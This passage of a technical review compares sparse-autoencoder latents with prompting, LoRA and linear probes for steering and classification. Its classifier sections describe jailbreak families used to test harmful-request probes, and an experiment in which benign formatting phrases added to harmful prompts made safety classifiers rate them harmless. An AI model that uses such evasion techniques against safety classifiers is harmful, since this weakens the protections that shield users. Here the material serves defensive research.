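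Suppose two of the five responses contain the concept but ignore the request, the other three answer the request without the concept, and all five are fluent. AxBench would give every response 0. The other method averages each rating first, which gives 0.8 for the concept, 1.2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and an overall score of 1.16. Averaging first never lowers the score, and it raises the score most for methods that often fail on one rating. The 0.470 for layer 31 is therefore not comparable with the 0.401 that AxBench reports for ReFT-r1, although Arad and colleagues rank the SAE first among representation-based methods at that layer.

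The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average. If latents score 0.5 on 200 concepts and 0.15 on another 300, the average is 0.29. Dropping the 300 raises it to 0.5 without improving steering for any concept, and leaves no latent for steering the dropped concepts. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained after filtering in the AxBench test. In their experiment across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of the latents.

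Liu and colleagues measured the area under a curve of steering score against coverage, which does account for lost concepts. On AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, their agent's selection scored 30.5 per cent higher than the output-score filter and 23.2 per cent higher than no filter, so the output-score filter scored about 6 per cent lower than no filter.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed AxBench's scoring more closely and gives better evidence for the filter. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested 100 latents from each. Without selection, the average scores were between 0.133 and 0.171, similar to AxBench's. Selecting by output score raised them to between 0.233 and 0.292. A new criterion, which favours latents that most change the model's confidence about its next token, raised them to between 0.289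 and 0.399. But Wang and colleagues sorted latents into tiers by this criterion, tested the tiers on steering and kept the best one for each SAE, so the scores for the new criterion may be somewhat inflated. Choosing latents by their effect on the output seems to help, but probably by less than a factor of three, and the scores remain low.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels altogether. They worked on layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs that have about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 10 or 11. Their procedure has six steps:

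1. Collect posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. The tags that users gave their posts, such as "baseball", serve as labels.
2. Treat each latent as a probe with a single unit. It predicts a tag if the latent is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They try shares from 5 to 95 per cent and keep the best one for each latent and tag.
3. Score every pairing of a latent with a tag by calibrated F1, explained below.
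4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 pairs with the highest calibrated F1.
6. Steer with each latent by fixing its activity at one of 20 strengths. For each pair, they choose the strength on 15 responses and score it on another five, then repeat this with different splits.

F1 is a standard score that combines precision, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it catches. It depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The calibrated version is

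calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Here TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, FP is the number of untagged posts it flags, FN is the number of tagged posts it misses, and π is the share of posts that are tagged. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which gives the F1 that the latent would have if one post in a thousand were tagged.

If 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", w is about 10. One latent might flag 60 of these 100 posts and 5 others, while a second flags 80 and 50 others. Their ordinary F1 scores are close, at 0.73 and 0.70, but their calibrated scores are 0.57 and 0.23, because the calibration strongly favours the latent with fewer false alarms. Jørgensen and Hansen think the calibration helps because users tend to leave out tags for secondary topics. A post about PhD applications may mention Europe in passing, and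 a heavy penalty for flagging it raises the threshold until only posts largely about Europe count. The calibration may not be essential, though, because ordinary F1 also seemed to work well in a later run.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned these settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and kept layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had on the same model in AxBench (around 0.6), but prompting still did better. They also ran 100 random latents with their published labels, and these scored about as badly as AxBench had found. This suggests that the higher scores don't simply come from a more lenient test, a possibility that is harder to rule out for Arad and colleagues' results.

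Removing the output-score filter lowered the scores only modestly. The pipeline seems to find both better latents and better names for them. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected latents their old published labels, the latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter.

AxBench had also tried choosing latents by how well they recognise a concept, but it hadn't helped. The results may differ because AxBench took the best latent for each concept, however poor the match, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched every possible pair of concept and latent and kept the 50 best. This let them ignore any concept that had no good latent.

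### Whether SAEs really match LoRA

Pairing 131,000 latents with a few hundred tags gives tens of millions of possible pairs. Testing the best 50 shows what the SAE's best latents can do, but gives little evidence about the chance of finding a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. If "cricket" isn't among the 50, the pipeline can't steer towards it. By contrast, AxBench tested LoRA on all 500 concepts on its list.

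The concepts are also easier. Stack Exchange tags are mostly a word or two, while AxBench's labels are often long and vague. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the published labels too, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the model understanding simple labels better. LoRA would probably benefit as well, since clearer labels should produce clearer training examples. But Jørgensen and Hansen reproduced only the SAE and prompting baselines, and took the LoRA figure from AxBench, where it came from different concepts and layers.

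LoRA's score can also vary a lot on the same concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained new LoRAs on AxBench's 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, and they scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 for the original ones. The newer test used shorter responses and different instructions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, matching AxBench's LoRA score is weak evidence that SAE latents would match a well-tuned LoRA on the same task.

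Jørgensen and Hansen considered whether the SAE improved only because short labels are easier for the judge to recognise. They pointed out that on the concept rating alone, the selected latents came close to prompting, whereas latents with published labels were far behind. Easier labels should help both methods, so the narrower gap is good evidence that the selected latents do introduce their concepts.

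If the concept ratings are nearly equal, prompting's remaining lead must come mostly from fluency and relevance. For example, when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered with a "China" latent wrote a guide to Beijing. The response got a concept rating of 2, but it had nothing to do with the question and scored 0 overall. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and think it makes SAEs less useful in production. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports a similar trade-off for activation steering in general. No activation-editing method in its comparison had a stronger effect than prompting without also having more side effects. Its SAE latents were chosen with AxBench's two selection methods, so better chosen latents might do less damage.

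The result may not carry over to other models either. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the published Llama Scope SAEs.

These retests show that SAE latents can be useful for steering. Some latents reliably bring a recognisable topic into the text, and labelled data can help find them. But a person who starts with a particular concept cannot be sure that any of these latents represents it.

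### Does a sparser or more interpretable SAE steer better?

AxBench used SAEs with a fairly high L0, because those were the ones with published labels. Results from Wang and colleagues suggested that this might have lowered the SAEs' scores. They compared the steering scores of their 90 SAEs with interpretability scores, again based on predicting a latent's activity from its description. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in about 65 per cent of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but −0.22 for those with an L0 of about 520. There were just 15 SAEs at each of these levels, and only the result for an L0 of 50 was clearly distinguishable from chance.

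Jørgensen and Hansen ran their pipeline on both sparser and denser SAEs and found little difference in steering. They present this as contrary to Wang and colleagues, but both findings can be true. Wang and colleagues measured whether interpretability predicts steering at a given L0, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the chosen latents steer. Dense SAEs could contain many latents that steer well even if an average interpretability score doesn't help identify the best SAE. A high L0 is therefore probably not the main reason for SAEs' low scores on AxBench.

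Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears once they select good latents, with a correlation of −0.07. But they correlate interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best latents.

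### Doubts about the judge

The judge may have scored some responses too low. Jørgensen and Hansen found several that seemed to contain the right concept, or something close to it, but got a concept rating of 0. A "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish. A "training" latent made it fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. With a "cavalry" latent, the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse.

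Mistakes like these would probably hurt SAEs more than prompting, since a prompted model tends to mention the concept by name. But the judge may be right about the horse. If the latent represents horses, "cavalry" is the wrong label, and a generous rating would hide the mismatch. In a trial with Danish university students, Jørgensen and Hansen found that people tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some ratings. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but the trial was too small to settle this.

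### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

An SAE can also be useful when someone has a specific problem and a suitable latent happens to exist. In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and others described such a case on the blog of Tilde Research, an interpretability group. The company Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to expose bugs. The tests were not supposed to contain regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), but the model kept including them. Benchify had tried better prompts and asked a second model to rewrite the answers, but neither worked.

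Karvonen et al. used SAE latents to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them. This worked better than detecting and steering with directions from supervised probes trained on datasets they built themselves. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the Alignment Forum, Marks gives two reasons for the SAE's success. Examples that isolated the behaviour were hard to collect, and steering with the latents had fewer side effects than the alternatives. The original prompt was already long and complicated, so strengthening its rule about regular expressions made the model break other rules.

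The task also suits SAE latents better than AxBench's does. The code shifts the model's activations by an amount that depends on how active the chosen latents are, so it can leave most of the text unchanged. In AxBench, steering with the SAE has to add a concept to every response, whether or not the concept belongs there.

Marks was less sure that the probes had been a fair test. He thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their training data, and guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAE. He also expected the problem to disappear with larger models that follow detailed instructions better. The researchers hadn't considered a simpler baseline. A program can easily spot a regular expression in finished code, so Benchify could discard any output that contains one and generate another. The SAE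 method was a demonstration, and Benchify had not put it into production.

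## Classification with SAE latents against ordinary linear probes

There is a general reason to expect SAEs to help when good training examples are hard to collect, as they were in the Benchify case. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation vector. With only 100 training examples, some choice of weights will nearly always separate the positives from the negatives, even if the labels are random, so the probe can fit chance patterns in the sample. A probe limited to 16 SAE latents is much less able to do this. If each latent also stands for a real concept, any pattern the probe finds is more likely to hold for new examples.

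*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this argument with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled training data, and with test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

### 113 datasets and one recipe for SAE probes

The tests use 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement logically follows from another. The probes take as input Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation vector at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text.

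To build an SAE probe, the experimenters run the training examples through a published SAE and compute a gap for each latent:

gap = |average activity on positive examples − average activity on negative examples|

They keep the k latents with the largest gaps and train a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, on those latents alone. A latent that averages 2.0 on positives and 0.5 on negatives has a gap of 1.5, so it ranks above one that averages 0.1 on positives and 0.9 on negatives, which has a gap of 0.8. The gap doesn't account for how much a latent varies within each class, so a latent with a large gap and noisy activations can displace one with a smaller gap that separates the classes more reliably.

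The experimenters used k = 16 and k = 128, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. At each size they chose the SAE with the highest L0, because denser SAEs and larger values of k had given better probes in a trial run. That trial used test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs.

The baselines are five classifiers that work on the full activation vector: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

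### The quiver of arrows

With several SAE probes per dataset, at least one will sometimes beat the baselines on the test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who has to choose a classifier before seeing the test results. They call the practitioner's collection of methods a "quiver of arrows". The practitioner picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and then uses it on the test set. The measure is

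improvement = test AUROC of the pick with SAE probes available − test AUROC of the pick without them

Suppose the scores on one dataset are as follows:

| Classifier | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets a test score of 0.89. If the SAE probe is available, the practitioner picks it instead and gets 0.87, so the improvement is −0.02. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.88 in validation, the practitioner would not have picked it, and the improvement would be 0 regardless of its test score.

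The procedure puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because each extra SAE probe is another chance for an overfit probe to get a high validation score by luck and displace a better baseline. But this can't fully explain the results, because SAE probes also did worse than the baselines in direct comparisons of test scores.

### Results in each condition

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
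| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Quiver | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent positives | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered test examples | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

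Under standard conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do worse here because an SAE discards some information and a full probe has enough data to learn from.

If the argument about overfitting is right, SAE probes should help most when data is scarce. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the experimenters broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At the smallest dataset sizes, the quiver comparison was therefore close to a direct contest between SAE probes and the baselines, and SAE probes still gave no meaningful gain.

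The quiver selects a probe by its validation score. This doesn't work when labels are wrong, because the validation labels are wrong too, or when the data shifts, because the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples. In both cases, the experimenters instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe fixed in advance. With flipped labels, the SAE probe scored higher on many individual datasets but lower on average.

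Kantamneni and colleagues repeated every test except the one on shifted data on Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE from Llama Scope. SAEs had a larger advantage on a few datasets than they had on any dataset with Gemma, but they gave no gain on average.

The choice of layer may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. The experimenters used layer 20 for every dataset because the baselines did best there. A model might represent a concept with one or two distinct directions at layer 12 but with a weak mixture of many at layer 20. A probe with 16 latents can't add up thousands of weak signals the way a full probe can. A fairer comparison would include every method at several layers. This might improve the SAE results on some datasets, though it would have to do so on many to change the overall result.

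### A latent that knows "living room" only in English

The shifted-data results are the most surprising, because a latent for a real concept should work wherever the concept appears. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the cause in three datasets where SAE probes had done badly, including the one about living rooms, which has training sentences in English and shifted test sentences in French.

The best latent, automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", has an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The experimenters had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activity on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The latent therefore responds mainly to an English expression of the concept its label describes.

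They also checked whether the probe was relying on irrelevant latents. They took the eight latents with the largest gaps, had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their labels were, and dropped the least relevant. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a question-answering dataset, but pruning failed on the third dataset. These gains are small compared with the loss from the shift. Pruning could not help much in the living-room case because none of the eight latents scored above 0.65 in French. The highest-scoring one was labelled as being about laboratory equipment, and o1 had ranked it last.

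### How the baseline reads the prompt

All the probes so far read only the last token, and in that setting SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Many SAE studies instead use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation on any token in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used max-pooling, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6 per cent.

But this compares a method that reads the whole prompt with one that reads a single token. Max-pooling the raw neurons doesn't solve the problem, because different neurons' highest values can come from different tokens. Suppose a concept lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 4). They score 1.8 and 3.2 along this direction. Max-pooling the neurons gives (3, 4), which scores 5, though neither token scores above 3.2. A latent avoids this because it combines the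 neurons at each token before max-pooling.

A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

score = sum over tokens of softmax(xₜ · q) × (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, v determines what the probe detects, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 3 and 0 for xₜ · q, and −1, 4 and −1 for xₜ · v. The weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the prompt scores about 3.5. A probe with the same v that read only the last token would score −1 and miss the concept.

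Adding this attention-pooled probe as an alternative to the last-token baseline reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7 per cent. On one hate-speech dataset, for example, the best SAE probe scored 0.788, which beat the last-token baseline (0.722) but not the attention-pooled probe (0.812).

The paper reports 60 datasets for this comparison, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46. The pattern is plausible, but the drop from 19.6 to 8.7 per cent is a difference of only five datasets.

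### Anthropic's earlier positive result

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE latents could match or slightly beat raw activations at detecting prompts about bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other sets. Max-pooled latents did best on the synthetic prompts, but raw activations did better on the only human-written set. The largest SAE advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and raw activations had 0.90.

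Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results differ from those of Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. The bioweapons data may be one of the few cases that favour SAEs, or the baseline may have been too weak because it max-pooled the raw neurons. Bricken and colleagues also tried last-token probes, and report that max-pooling helped both the SAE and raw-neuron classifiers on the synthetic prompts. They suggested that attention pooling might improve both. The weak-baseline explanation is plausible but unproven, because Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to the data and couldn't check whether an attention-pooled probe would have closed the gap.

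The result on translated prompts seems to conflict with the living-room latent's failure in translation. One difference is that Anthropic's classifier could combine many latents. Another is that the SAE used for this test was trained on a mix that was 90 per cent biology text, which gave it a large amount of relevant unlabelled data that the raw-activation probe didn't have. This is a legitimate advantage for anyone willing to train an SAE for each subject, but the result is less informative about the general-purpose SAEs that most of these studies use.

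### Wrong labels and accidental clues

The main exception in Kantamneni and colleagues' results involves CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences that activated it were labelled grammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco."

The experimenters had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the correct label. By this standard, 25 per cent of the original labels were wrong. The experimenters then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the corrected ones. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best, an SAE probe with 128 latents came second, and logistic regression on raw activations did much worse. The argument for SAEs implies this kind of robustness. A classifier with one latent learns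 little more than a cut-off, so it can't pick up the labellers' mistakes.

On all the sentences, however, the three classifiers were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels. If it were 30 points better on the mislabelled quarter, for instance, it would have to be 10 points worse on the other three quarters. The experimenters also found mislabelled sentences, including the tobacco sentence, by looking at where logistic regression disagreed most confidently with the labels. The latent's advantage in CoLA also didn't appear in the test with randomly flipped labels, perhaps because human mistakes about grammar follow patterns that a full probe can learn.

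Inspecting latents can also reveal when a classifier relies on an accidental clue. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent active mainly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written texts usually ended with a full stop, and the human ones often ended with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same clue without an SAE by running the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and checking where it scored highest. Another latent, which seems to track text length, had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three news-topic datasets, so a high score on those datasets doesn't show that a probe recognises the topic.

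Bricken and colleagues used an SAE latent to attack their classifiers. The latent showed that their training data linked requests for academic formatting with harmless prompts, so they added phrases such as "Aim for 2000 words" to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated almost all of them harmless. Phrases they found by inspecting individual neurons, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had far less effect. The SAE made the weakness easier to find, though it was not a much better classifier here.

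### Harmful requests under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more detailed test on a single task. They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They labelled such requests "harmful" even if a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) made the model comply. They expected an SAE probe to do better on jailbreaks it had not seen in training, because it would depend on a few relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

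| | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Prompts that only sound harmful, and an internal chat set |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four, including role-play and a string of adversarial characters | Two others ("evil confidant" and "pliny") |
| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Put it in capitals, find synonyms |

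The last row makes the task harder because a question about how many words a dangerous request contains is harmless, even though it includes all the dangerous words. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 unfamiliar test examples. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

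Smith and colleagues tried to rule out poor SAE training as the reason the latents did worse than the linear probe. The published SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so Smith and colleagues finetuned them on such responses. This helped noticeably, and the best single latent sometimes came close to the linear probe, but a gap remained. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector also did slightly worse than one trained on the original, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. Max-pooling made little difference, perhaps because the model already gathers the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn.

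The linear probe did well partly because of the SAE. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one responding to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have relied on these differences too and done worse on the unfamiliar data. The team thinks it could have found the differences without the SAE, given more time.

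### Replications from 2026

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much these results can depend on the model. Fomin trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or web pages, and tested each one on a dataset left out of its training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for SAE latents. The two came from different layers, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since raw activations from the SAE's layer had slightly higher accuracy than those used in the comparison. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE latents did better, with an average accuracy of 76.2 per cent against 68.3 for raw activations.

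On Llama, the SAE probe was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of the 17 held-out datasets, although its average accuracy was 7.3 points lower. About 5 of those points came from one large dataset of hidden instructions, on which the SAE probe scored 26 per cent and the raw probe 63.

Using SAE latents did not stop the classifier from relying on accidental clues. Fomin checked whether each of the 50 most heavily weighted latents kept its weight when he removed one dataset from training. The weights of 28 per cent of these latents on Llama and 44 per cent on Gemma fell by more than half or changed sign. Those latents had helped mainly by indicating which dataset a prompt came from.

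His results are also less favourable to the linear probe than DeepMind's. On Llama, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test examples come from the same datasets, but 0.912 on unseen datasets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful, on a set unrelated to the training data. A cut-off chosen on one dataset also didn't work on another. Linear probes are still attractive because they need so little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found them competitive with finetuned classifiers at detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared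 with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE latents with linear probes on raw activations, using eight text datasets on more ordinary topics. On Pythia-70M, both methods averaged 92.21 per cent accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE averaged 94.63 per cent and the linear probe 95.62. The SAE scored lower on seven of the eight datasets, and its lead on the other was smaller than the margin of error.

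They blame the directions that SAEs learn, not the idea of describing activations with a few active concepts. In artificial data, where the correct directions were known, a search for the best sparse combination of them stayed about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations of concepts. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the same search, while keeping the SAE's directions, did not help much, so the encoder was not the main problem. An older way of learning directions, based on the same kind of search, scored 0.92 against 0.83 for linear probes when there were up to 500 concepts, but fell behind them with many more. On Gemma it averaged 95.79, only 0.17 points above the linear probe. This is weak evidence that better directions would make a practical difference, though the Gemma test didn't involve new combinations of concepts, where the method should help most.

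In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new SAE design on the same 113 datasets. It improved only marginally on earlier SAEs there, much as Kantamneni and colleagues had found no significant trend across eight older designs. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs have answered the original objections, but their tests limit every method to a small number of coordinates. The raw-activation baseline can therefore use only a handful of neurons, which makes it much easier to beat than a linear probe that can use all of them.

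Some recent work reports success without claiming to beat a probe. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier that checks whether a few SAE latents are active. It doesn't require training a classifier on the latents, and a person can see which latents caused a text to be flagged. It still needs labels, because the researchers chose the latents by counting how often each was active on toxic and clean examples.

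Differences in baselines probably explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares Kantamneni and colleagues' results with positive results from Jack Gallifant and others, who used last-token baselines. Both studies pooled SAE latents over tokens, so pooling alone can't explain the difference. The two studies also used different models, datasets and ways of selecting latents, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

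### What a classifier's score says about an explanation

Even if SAE latents had outperformed ordinary linear probes, that would not have shown that the model uses the latents, and the same is true of any probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues also make this point.

When SAE latents do worse than a linear probe, the result is also hard to interpret. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. A linear probe could still detect it by combining hundreds of weak signals, while an SAE that correctly identified the model's concepts would have no latent for it. Or Gemma may have a concept that nearly matches the benchmark's definition but differs in some cases. A latent for that concept would be marked wrong in those cases, even though it would predict the model's behaviour better. One reader of the DeepMind post therefore suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will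 refuse a request, instead of human-chosen labels.

Marks argued that these experiments test whether a sparse probe, which depends on only a few sensible concepts, generalises better to new situations. He thought it might not, even with a perfect SAE. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted a narrow loss, but thought the gap was large enough to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team decided to put less effort into SAEs partly because of other failures.

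Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. Someone with labelled examples who needs a classifier should start with a linear probe, probably one that pools over tokens. The results are much weaker evidence about whether SAE latents can help a person understand a model, since most of these probes used automatically selected latents and nobody's understanding affected the outcome. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents' labels and decide which latents a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of this test in their pruning experiment, with o1 in place of a person, and it improved the AUROC by at most 0.052.

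## Random controls and the reliability of SAE benchmarks

Comparisons with linear probes and prompts test whether SAEs are the best tool for a job. They don't show how much of an SAE's score comes from what it learned, or whether a better SAE would score higher. Researchers have compared trained SAEs with partly random ones to see how much the learning matters, and the trained ones usually score higher, though sometimes by very little. They have also audited the benchmarks to see whether better SAEs score higher, and found that most scores are too noisy to rank similar SAEs.

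### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activation vectors from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then built each vector by adding up about 20 of them at random strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the SAEs had the right size and sparsity for the data. Two measures show how well the SAEs did:

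explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activation vectors)

recovery of a feature = highest cosine similarity between the feature and any decoder direction

Cosine similarity is 1 for two parallel directions and 0 for two at right angles. A feature counts as recovered if its similarity is above 0.8.

In the simpler version of the test, every feature is equally common. Three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK). The task was possible, since a plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

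In the second version, the most common features appear in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to how concepts occur in real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

The 9 per cent figure overstates the problem. Feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE that misses the remaining features may have been trained on very few examples of them. The simpler test is stronger evidence against the three designs because none of its features are rare.

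In its February 2026 abstract, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gave the 9 per cent figure for SAEs in general and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised paper, Korznikov and colleagues attribute the low figures to three of the four designs and present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They also found that TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, so success on artificial data may be a poor guide to success on a language model.

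### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations nobody knows the right features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a nearly frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
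- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The nearly frozen version was based on an observation about ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, one SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. Most of its decoder directions had hardly moved by then. Perhaps SAEs reconstruct well by making small adjustments to random directions, without finding the directions the model uses.

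The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is RAVEL's Disentangle score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
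| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their controls match trained SAEs, which is too strong, though the gaps are smaller than one would hope for between a trained SAE and a partly random one. The best control for each test scored 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 on explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen decoder does well on single-latent probing and badly on causal editing, while the nearly frozen decoder does the opposite. In the paper's significance tests, the trained SAEs were clearly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

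The controls are also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a nearly frozen direction has essentially no chance of starting close enough to a given feature to reach it. But it can still turn a long way towards the feature. If r is the starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, then

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

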